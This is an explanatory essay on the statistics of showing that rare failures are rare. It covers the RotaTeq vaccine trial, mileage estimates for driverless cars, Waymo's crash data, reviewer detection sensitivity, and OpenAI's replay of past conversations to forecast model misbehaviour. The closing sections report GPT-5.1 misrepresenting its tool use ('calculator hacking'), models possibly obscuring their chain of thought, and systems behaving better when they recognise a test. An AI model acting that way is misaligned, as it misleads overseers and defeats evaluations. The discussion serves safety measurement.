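In 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. After a year of use, doctors confirmed that the vaccine could cause intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. According to the review *Rotavirus Vaccines*, there were signs of the problem in the trials before licensing, but those trials lacked the statistical power to demonstrate it. Later estimates of the risk ranged from 1 in 9,474 to 1 in 4,670 vaccinated infants.

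Merck was then developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and needed a trial large enough to find a harm of that size. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) explains how the company designed the trial. Infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries received three doses of either the vaccine or a placebo. The trial needed a placebo group because intussusception also occurs naturally, at about 50 cases per 100,000 infants a year at that age. Staff contacted the families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and a committee checked every suspected case without knowing which infants had received the vaccine.

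The plan had separate rules for stopping the trial because of danger and for ending it with a pass. After each confirmed case, an independent safety board checked whether the infant had received the vaccine and compared the running totals with a boundary fixed in advance. The board could recommend ending the trial as soon as the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk (the risk with the vaccine divided by the risk with the placebo) rose above 1. With exact intervals, this would take at least six cases among vaccinated infants if there were none in the placebo group. A separate boundary covered the first seven days after a dose, when most of the harm from RotaShield had occurred.

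The trial's designers chose not to correct for checking the data after every case. These repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, but the designers preferred that error to leaving infants exposed to a harmful vaccine. A shadow run has less need to stop quickly, because its failures cause no damage and stopping early only saves time.

To pass, the trial needed at least 60,000 infants and an *upper* end of the interval no higher than 10. If the first 60,000 were not enough for a pass, Merck would add infants in groups of 10,000, up to 100,000. The limit of ten times the normal risk was stricter than it sounds. The planners expected only eight cases among the first 60,000 infants if the vaccine was harmless. With eight cases, the trial could pass only if no more than four were in the vaccine group.

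Because the rules interact, Heyse and colleagues estimated the power by simulation, with 10,000 random sequences of cases in each run. A harmless vaccine had a 94% chance of passing and a 6% chance of being stopped by mistake. A vaccine that raised the risk sixfold or more would almost certainly have hit a boundary. One with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85% or 91% chance of hitting a boundary, depending on which of two earlier studies supplied that pattern.

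At 60,000 infants the evidence did not meet the criterion, so Merck enrolled another 10,000. A fixed design would have needed about 85,000. Vesikari and colleagues published the counts in *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006). Within 42 days of a dose, there were six cases among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 given the placebo. The estimated relative risk was 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.4. The estimate is higher than six divided by five because the statisticians adjusted it for the sequential design. In the year after the first dose, the vaccine group had 12 cases and the placebo group had 15.

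RotaTeq passed, but its confidence interval reached 6.4, so the trial did not rule out a smaller harm than RotaShield's. Early monitoring after licensing found no increase in risk either. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* reports that one American cohort study of infants vaccinated between May 2006 and February 2010 also found no increase. Other studies found a small increase. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* puts the excess for RotaTeq and a competing vaccine, Rotarix, at roughly 1 to 6 cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants in five countries, though studies in sub-Saharan Africa found none.

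Among the trial's 34,035 vaccinated infants, that excess would mean 0.3 to 2 extra cases, too few to distinguish from chance. Pooling trials did not reveal the excess either. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combined 25 trials of five rotavirus vaccines, with 200,594 infants, and counted 11 cases within 31 days among the vaccinated and 9 among the unvaccinated.

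## How many miles would show that a driverless car is safe

Road deaths raise the same difficulty as the rotavirus vaccines, but on a larger scale, since Americans drive about 92 million miles for every death. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show how their safety compares with that record. They concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone.

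### The RAND calculation

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock take this as the rate that a driverless car has to match or beat. They apply the counting model, treating each mile as one exposure, and require 95% confidence. To turn miles into years, they imagine 100 test cars, more than any company was known to have, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. This fleet would cover 100 × 25 × 24 × 365, or 21.9 million miles a year. Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

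If nobody dies during the trial, the exact formula for a clean run gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles,

which would take the fleet 12.5 years. The rule of three gives the same figure. As with the database agent, a car exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of a clean run this long.

A clean run is the best case, because even a very good car will be in a fatal crash sooner or later. Kalra and Paddock therefore also ask how long it would take to measure the death rate to within 20%. After x deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √x, which is 1.96/√x as a share of the count. For that share to be 0.2, the number of deaths must be

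x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96.

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

Showing that the car is safer than human drivers takes even longer. If its true death rate is 20% below the human rate, a trial of 5 billion miles would have a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence. To raise that chance, called the trial's power, to 80%, the fleet would need 518 years to drive just over 11 billion miles.

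The calculation gives much smaller figures for injuries and crashes, which are more common:

| What the trial should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, after a clean run | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
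| A rate below the human one, if the car is 20% better (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row depends heavily on how much safer than human drivers the car is assumed to be. If it were only 5% better, Kalra and Paddock's figure for deaths would rise to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock give no example for a much better car, and their approximation is unreliable when the trial contains fewer than about 30 deaths. The exact method from the previous section gives about 1.8 billion miles for a car that halves the death rate and about 580 million for one that cuts it by 80%, again with at least 80% power.

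Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot schemes, regulations that authorities revise as evidence comes in, and other kinds of testing alongside road miles. They don't argue that driverless cars should stay off the road until someone has driven these distances. A later section covers other researchers' versions of the calculation, which use evidence from before the trial.

### Two other estimates

Wachenfeld and Winner, two German engineers, made a similar calculation for a car that drives itself on motorways. German drivers cover an average of 662 million kilometres of motorway between fatal accidents, compared with 210 million on all German roads. Wachenfeld and Winner assume that the automated car is twice as safe as human drivers, and they want a 50% chance of showing with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. The trial must then be about ten times as long as that motorway average, or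 6.62 billion kilometres (4.1 billion miles). Motorways need a longer trial than roads in general, even though they are easy to drive on, because human drivers have fatal accidents there less often.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the public will want driverless cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers. They put the human rate at one death per million hours of driving, so the target is one death per billion hours, or one per 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour.

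This figure is too low by the standards of the RAND calculation. It covers only enough miles to expect one death, whereas a run without a death must cover enough miles to expect three to give 95% confidence. One death per million hours at 30 miles an hour is also 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about three times the rate that Kalra and Paddock use. Showing a thousandfold improvement on the RAND benchmark would take 275 billion miles without a death. The well-known estimates therefore differ mainly in their standards of safety and hardly at all in their statistics.

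### Counting crashes instead of deaths

The table above suggests a shorter trial. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposes counting crashes rather than deaths, because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. About a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

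Hars, on the website Driverless Future, argues that the largest flaw in the RAND argument is that it ignores non-fatal crashes. He points out that the rates of fatal and non-fatal crashes are correlated, so a car that is much better than human drivers at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too. He finds it very hard to think of a reason a driverless car would injure far fewer people than human drivers do but kill more.

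This is a sensible expectation, but a count of crashes cannot confirm it. An upper bound on crashes is also an upper bound on fatal crashes, but human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death, so that bound is far too loose to be useful. To tighten it, testers have to assume that the driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers. If the car had half as many crashes but each was three times as likely to kill, deaths would rise by 50%, and a million-mile trial would show only the drop in crashes.

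Driverless cars crash differently from human-driven ones. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal reports on automated vehicles with a national sample of crashes between human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, whereas the two were equally common for human-driven cars. These differences may well favour driverless cars, but they mean that we cannot simply assume the ratio of deaths to crashes is the same as for human drivers.

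### Which human driver to compare with

The RAND benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Hars argues that no society would forgive an algorithm for causing as many accidents as these drivers do, and he wants a stricter standard. That is a fair demand, but it makes the trial longer. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing all those crashes from the benchmark but leaving the miles unchanged would lower the human rate to 0.64 per 100 million miles and lengthen the clean run from 275 million miles to about 466 million. A proper correction would also remove the miles that drunk drivers drove, which are hard to estimate.

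Hars also objects that the RAND benchmark counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. His own figure of 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles raises the requirement to 291 million miles without a fatal crash.

A different correction to the units shortens the required run. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, uses this example to explain why a fleet that counts every crash involving its own cars needs a benchmark that counts crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the second figure reduces the crash-free run needed from about 1.6 million miles to about 900,000.

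The human rate also changes while the trial is running. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that uncertainty about the benchmark would require even more miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, with a jump from 1.11 to 1.37 around the start of the pandemic, when some people drove more dangerously. At the rate of 1.37, a driverless car would need only 219 million miles without a death, so the test could become easier just because people were driving worse. The database company doesn't have this problem because its managers set the tolerable rate themselves.

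### Whether every mile counts equally

Interstate highways carry about a quarter of American traffic but have only about 12% of the fatal crashes, according to Hars. A company in a hurry would tend to gather its test miles there. Average human drivers covering 275 million miles entirely on interstates would have about a 24% chance of avoiding a fatal crash, instead of the 5% the test is meant to allow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warn of "low value" miles on empty roads, where no other driver challenges the car.

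Hars suggests counting hours, or the number of intersections a car passes, since many accidents happen at intersections. A better unit would help, but driverless cars would still need to be compared with human drivers in similar conditions. Waymo operates in both San Francisco and Phoenix, and the human rate of crashes with a serious injury or death is almost four times as high in San Francisco, even excluding freeways. Waymo therefore compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

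The database company should make a similar check. If the agent mostly corrected addresses during its shadow run but will later mostly merge accounts, the company can infer little about the merges from 300,000 clean actions.

Hars also objects that the failure rate isn't constant after release, because a company can correct a fault in every car at once, and that the company can ground the whole fleet after a bad crash. Grounding limits the damage from a wrong decision, which is a good argument for a gradual release. But it doesn't reduce the number of miles needed to know the death rate, and a correction can introduce new faults (discussed in a later section). Hars also stresses that while release is delayed, people go on dying in crashes that a safer car would have avoided, which Kalra and Paddock acknowledge too. These deaths are a reason to accept weaker evidence when the expected benefit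 is large, but they don't make that evidence any stronger.

### Miles with a person at the wheel

Most of the early test miles had a trained operator in the driver's seat. By taking over, the operator may prevent a crash that the software would have caused, so the crash count measures the car and the operator together. Engineers have to work out afterwards what the car would have done, much as the company's staff have to judge whether a proposed deletion would have been permanent.

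Developers have often cited the number of such interventions, or disengagements, as a sign of safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a car can easily avoid them by driving where there is little traffic. They also doubt that near-crashes predict crashes in the rare, difficult cases, which the later section on very rare failures discusses. A pure shadow run, in which a person drives, also can't show how other drivers would respond to the system's manoeuvres, because the system only logs them.

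Supervised miles therefore don't belong in the same total as miles driven without a human driver. Waymo reports its driverless miles separately as "rider-only" miles, though its cars can still request information from a remote worker in confusing situations.

### What Waymo's cars have done

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total had been 220 million three months earlier, according to Waymo (2026). The fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times as much as the 100 cars in the RAND calculation. At that rate, it would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months.

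Waymo publishes the rates and the differences from human drivers, from which the following approximate counts can be worked out:

| Crashes that involved | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An injury, in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
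| An injury, in a crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| An injury, in a crash with a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Chance does not plausibly explain any of these differences. After three failures, the 95% upper bound on the average number of failures is 7.75 (see the earlier table of bounds). Even at that bound, Waymo's rate of serious crashes would be about 87% below the human rate.

Some of the narrower comparisons remain unclear. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, while human drivers would have had 13 over the same distance, but the difference is not statistically significant. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no crashes with a serious injury, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the distance driven there, with about a 15% chance of having none.

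Other comparisons are broadly consistent with this. In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes. Jang cites a 2026 analysis by Teoh and colleagues, which found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police.

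Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison by the insurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars, so the advantage can't come mainly from Waymo's cars being newer.

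Part of the reduction in injuries may be because driverless taxis are often empty. Jang found no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes. In the crashes Jang used to compare severity, somebody was hurt in 14% of those with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of those with a human driver. By this measure, empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity. They don't explain the whole reduction, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as crashes with injuries.

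It is also unclear how many of the remaining crashes the driverless cars caused. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The review relies on Waymo's own descriptions, and operators' descriptions can be misleading. Jang had a language model read operators' accounts of 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, and the model identified only seven of them as such.

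The review also describes a crash that Waymo's comparison with human drivers would leave out. In October 2025 a Waymo strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison covers only crashes on surface streets in which something touched the Waymo. Police data on human drivers also omit vehicles that nothing touched, so the contact requirement is consistent, but it leaves out crashes that a badly stopped car causes without being hit.

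The results apply to the places where the cars drove. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow.

### Deaths are still unsettled

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish a separate count of them. Its figures still allow a rough upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes. Three crashes in the comparison involved a serious injury or a death, so any fatal crash should be among them, although some crashes may be missing because Waymo could not get the police report. The upper bound is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, and 2.9 if all three were. Even 1.1 is no better than the national rate for human drivers, which is only a rough benchmark for city streets.

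Kalra and Paddock were therefore right about deaths, and that no developer would settle that question before releasing its cars. Waymo collected its 271 million miles in public service, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough. But Kalra and Paddock were too pessimistic about injuries. They thought a comparison would be practical only if the cars were at least 25% better than human drivers, and would not be quick even then. Waymo's cars were so much better that a study of their first 7.1 million rider-only miles found 80% fewer crashes with injuries, as Jang recounts.

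A trial that counts deaths would also have to allow for some deaths that no driver in the car's place could have prevented. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so one such crash could fail a trial that allows no deaths. The 580-million-mile plan for a car that cuts deaths by 80% allows two fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars are that safe and keep driving 4 million miles a week, they will reach that distance around the end of 2027.

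## Failures that happen in the run but are not recorded

A failure in a shadow run leaves only a line in a log, not the damaged car and insurance claim that usually follow a serious road crash, so reviewers may not recognise it. The database agent's proposal to delete an account may be routine or disastrous, depending on whether the account was really a duplicate and whether last night's backup includes it.

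A clean record can therefore mean that the agent never failed or that the reviewers missed its failures. The bounds so far assume that reviewers catch every failure.

### Correcting the bound

**Detection sensitivity**, s, is the share of the failures occurring in the run that the reviewers or automated graders recognise. If the agent fails with probability p per action, and reviewers recognise each failure with probability s, then each action adds a failure to the record with probability s × p. The chance that n actions leave a clean record is

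(1 − sp)^n ≈ e^(−spn).

Setting this to 5% gives spn = 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is

p = 3/(s·n).

If reviewers recognise every failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n actions with no recorded failure is 3/n. If they recognise only 80% of failures, the company needs 3/(0.8 × 0.00001) = 375,000 such actions instead of 300,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, which takes 188 days instead of 150. If it stops at 150 days anyway, an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%.

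| Share of failures recognised | Clean actions needed | Days | Chance that an agent at the limit passes a 150-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300,000 | 150 | 5% |
| 90% | 333,000 | 167 | 7% |
| 80% | 375,000 | 188 | 9% |
| 50% | 600,000 | 300 | 22% |
| 10% | 3 million | 1,500 | 74% |

The bottom row applies to a company whose staff read a random tenth of the proposals, however carefully they read. The company would do better to have software flag every proposal that removes or overwrites data and have staff read all of those. Any failure the software does not flag then counts as missed, so s describes the software and the staff together.

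The same correction applies when the record contains failures. After one recorded failure, for example, the bound is 4.74/(s·n).

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and mark a harmless deletion as a failure, which may keep a good agent from passing. This is easier to correct than a missed failure, because the company only has to recheck the few flagged proposals instead of rereading all of them.

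### Planted failures

The company can't work out s from the run, because it doesn't know how many failures the reviewers missed. It can measure s by writing proposals that would destroy data, mixing them in with the agent's, and counting how many of the planted ones the reviewers flag.

Suppose they flag all 30 of 30. The chance of that is s^30, so the lowest sensitivity compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the solution of

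s^30 = 0.05,

which is 0.05^(1/30), or 0.905. This is the rule of three again, since the share that reviewers miss could still be almost 3/30. With s at 0.905, the trial takes 166 days.

The lower bound on s is much lower if the reviewers miss some of the planted failures. If they flag 24 of 30, the observed share is 0.8, but the lower bound is 0.643 and the trial takes 233 days. A company that wants to assume a sensitivity of 0.8 needs to plant at least 14 failures, and with exactly 14 the reviewers have to catch every one.

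The 166 days also depend on two bounds, one on s and one on the rate of recorded failures. Each has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the company could allow 2.5% for each, but with 30 planted failures the trial would then take 209 days. Planting more failures is better, because writing another fake proposal costs far less than running the trial for another day. If the company plants 300 and the reviewers catch them all, it can allow 1% for the bound on s and 4% for the bound on the failure rate, and finish in 164 days.

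Three hundred planted failures in 164 days is almost two a day, far more than any tolerable agent would produce. Reviewers who see a severe failure every day will probably stay more alert than reviewers who never see one. This is fine because s only has to be right for the trial period, but the company must spread the planted failures over the whole period. Planting them all in the first week would measure only how well reviewers read before they get bored.

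More seriously, the result applies only to failures that resemble the planted ones. Reviewers who always notice a command to empty a table may overlook a merge that overwrites a customer's order history. The staff who write the fake proposals will tend to choose disasters they already know how to recognise. Adding a second reviewer helps less than expected because both can miss the same failures. Two people who each catch 80% would together catch 96% if their misses were independent, but both will approve a harmful proposal if neither knows the fact that reveals the harm.

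### Steps that never happen

Some failures never reach the reviewers. Suppose the agent would merge two accounts, find leftover records that no longer belong to any customer, and permanently delete them. In the shadow run nobody carries out the merge, so there are no leftover records and the agent never proposes deleting them. If 30% of the agent's failures would arise this way, even perfect reviewers could record only 70% of its failures, and the company would have to divide its bound by 0.7 as well as by s. The company can't estimate that 30% by planting failures, because planted failures test only whether reviewers notice bad proposals.

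Developers of driverless cars have the same difficulty whenever a safety operator takes the wheel. In 2019 Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators on board. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) tried to work out what would have happened without the takeovers. They gave the car's position, speed and sensor recordings to the version of the software that had been driving, and simulated the next few seconds. They checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else on the road.

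An overlap doesn't always mean there would have been a collision, because other people would have reacted to what the car did. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, a car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps up the speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulated car slows down and the recorded driver behind it does not, the simulation will show a crash that would almost certainly not have happened. When paths overlapped, Schwall and colleagues therefore replaced the other person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake and swerve.

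More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact, but the rest changed the record considerably. The cars had actually touched something 20 times, a count that includes 65,000 miles driven without an operator, and the simulation added 27 contacts. In the simulation, two of the 20 real contacts were worse without the operator. Those two were counted as simulated, so the published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Five of the eight most serious contacts, in which an airbag went off or would have gone off, came from the simulation.

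These results depend on guesses about how other people would have reacted. In one simulation, the Waymo braked to a stop for a driver coming the wrong way at night, and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour because Schwall and colleagues assumed that such a driver would not swerve. Their model gives one reaction per situation, although real drivers vary. They describe such simulations as informative but not definitive, since some of the simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and some takeovers that looked harmless might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted.

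The simulation also stops at the first impact. In police data for similar roads, a later impact was worse than the first in about 1% of all collisions between vehicles but in about 5% of the fatal ones, so this simplification is reasonable for counting minor collisions but less so for counting deaths. None of the 47 contacts would have been likely to cause severe injury. Even if the simulation is perfect, the rule of three only bounds the rate of such crashes at about one in 2 million miles. Schwall and colleagues agree that the distance is too short to draw meaningful conclusions about them.

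Waymo (2020) describes another method, in which engineers replay entire recorded drives through new software. It covers millions of miles a day, but the simulation has to supply far more than the few seconds after a takeover, so the company considers the results less credible. Replaying old cases can also make new software look better than it is. Schwall and colleagues avoided testing Waymo's newest software on the 2019 takeovers because engineers had already used those takeovers to improve it. The database company would overrate a repaired agent in the same way if it tested the agent on the cases that led to the repair.

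In October 2016 Tesla announced something closer to a pure shadow run. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that the software would run in the background while the owner drove, and would record when it might have avoided or caused an accident. Elon Musk hoped the data would eventually persuade regulators to let the software act.

Such a record shows accidents the software would have prevented much better than accidents it would have caused. If the owner crashes, the data include the crash, and engineers can check whether the software would have braked sooner. If the software would have caused a crash, the data show only that, for example, it would have turned where the owner drove straight on. After that, the car's cameras film the owner's route, and engineers have to infer what would have happened on the software's route. Waymo needed only a few seconds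 of simulation because its software was driving until the operator on board took over.

Tesla has since submitted evidence from supervised driving for approval in Europe. Tesla's *Article 39* reports that its engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributes to the system. Tesla credits its safety record partly to the driver's ability to take over. That is fair for a product that requires an attentive driver, but it means this record can't show what the software would do alone. Even for the car and driver together, the upper bound on the rate is one such collision per 264,000 miles.

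The database company is better placed than either carmaker because it can give the agent a duplicate of the database on which its changes take effect, so that the purge follows the merge. The duplicate will drift away from the real database as staff handle the same cases differently, so the company will have to refresh it, say every night. The company would then miss only failures that take more than a day to develop or that depend on how customers and colleagues respond.

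### OpenAI's replay of past conversations

A chatbot in a shadow run can't converse with a user, because the user is replying to the existing chatbot. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues therefore simulate one response at a time in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026). They take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have an unreleased model write the next response. In early experiments, simulating longer exchanges did not improve their estimates much.

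An automated audit then searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another language model, following instructions called graders, counts cases of 20 known kinds, such as lying about a tool's results or producing hateful content. If OpenAI releases the tested model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the rates with their forecasts.

The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the study provides no direct evidence about misbehaviour that an attached file might trigger.

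### From 3/n to 20/n

Williams and colleagues also wanted to show that no new kind of misaligned behaviour had appeared above a certain rate in GPT-5.4's real use, so they audited about 700,000 real responses sampled after the release. If a behaviour never occurred in the sample, the rule of three would bound its rate at 3/700,000, or 0.43 in 100,000. Their threshold is almost seven times higher because they made two allowances.

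They did not rely on the audit to notice one odd response among 700,000. They assumed only that it would find any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviours and shared a 5% chance of error among them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is then the rate at which a behaviour has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With m for the average number of occurrences in the sample, as before, the equation is

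e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m⁹/9!) = 0.005.

The solution is m = 20.0, so the threshold is 20/700,000, or 2.86 in 100,000. Solving the same equation without one or both of the allowances shows how much each contributes.

| Occurrences needed for detection | New behaviours allowed for | m | Threshold per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 2.24 |
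| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.86 |

Most of the increase comes from requiring ten occurrences. With both allowances, the database company would need 2 million actions, or 1,000 days, to reach its limit of 1 in 100,000.

OpenAI's summary of the work gives a lower figure, saying that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages (0.5 in 100,000). A behaviour that rare would occur once on average in 200,000 responses, the size of the smaller samples, and would be absent from more than a third of such samples. In 700,000 responses, it would have a 97% chance of occurring at least once but only about a 1 in 300 chance of occurring at least ten times. A behaviour therefore begins to appear in the data at a rate of roughly 1 in 200,000, but the researchers would count on finding it only if it reached the threshold of 1 in 35,000.

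In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the simpler standard. They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and note that an event with a true rate of 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. This is the rule of three, which suits their study because they were counting known behaviours with a grader for each, but a search for unknown behaviours needs a wider margin.

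The effect of missed failures depends on why the audit misses them. If it detected each occurrence independently with a probability of only 41%, it would still have a 99.5% chance of detecting at least one out of ten. But if it classed a new behaviour as harmless every time, it would miss that behaviour however often it occurred.

The evidence that the audit can recognise new behaviours comes from a single case, known as calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught this before release when applied to a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. They call the result limited positive evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. Under the calculation used for planted failures, one catch in one attempt supports only the claim that the audit's sensitivity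 to new kinds of behaviour is at least 5%.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI reports that the forecasts of known behaviours were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. This is a good result for behaviours whose rates ranged from about one to several hundred in 100,000.

GPT-5.4's worst miss, again for calculator hacking, was much larger. The replay predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 responses, but the graders found 35.2 in real use, about 21 times as many. Chance can't explain a gap that large. For this behaviour, relying on the replay was like relying on reviewers who recognise only one failure in 21. A company with such reviewers would have to extend its 150-day trial to more than eight years.

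Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay and the real service. When they had GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations again, some rates still came out wrong, even though the model and the users' messages were the same. They suspect the main cause was their software for generating responses, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since replaced it. Without this source of error, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The remaining error came from changes in what users asked, which the next section covers.

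They also compared their forecasts with the simplest guess, that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. The replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. The statistical test gave a p-value of 0.66, and only a value below 0.05 would have counted as support for the replay. For calculator hacking, the simple guess was 11.0 in 100,000, which was also too low but much closer to the true rate than the replay's 1.7.

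The guess does well because many rates hardly changed between the two models. The replay came closer than the guess in eight of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5. Across three releases, it also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes of this size involving banned content, while OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts got seven right. This is the best argument for the method, because a developer most needs a warning when something is about to change. However, the researchers revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release, though before looking at the real rates, and the results for the earlier models were retrospective.

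Even a perfect forecast would not show that the graders find every failure. Williams and colleagues use the same graders before and after the release. If a grader overlooks half of all lies about tools in both the replay and real use, the two rates will still agree. The median error of 1.5 times therefore measures how closely the replay matches real use and leaves s unknown. To measure s, OpenAI would need to grade responses it already knows are bad, such as planted ones.

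The graders for misaligned behaviour also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error in those categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but the error roughly tripled for one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain. OpenAI warns that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intentions. The record would then show fewer failures even if the model's behaviour had not improved.

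### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Its failures then don't occur during the run, so neither a longer run nor more skilled reviewers would find them.

Williams and colleagues checked whether their replays look like tests. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.12% of the replays and 5.38% of the real conversations as evaluations. For conventional tests, including tests of coding and mathematics, it did so between 98.9% and 100% of the time. In most of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

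They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for mentions of being evaluated for alignment. These appeared in 0.007% of replays, 0.018% of real conversations and 26.8% of the tests designed to provoke scheming. This comparison is more direct because it concerns the model whose behaviour is in question, but it misses any suspicion that does not appear in the chain of thought.

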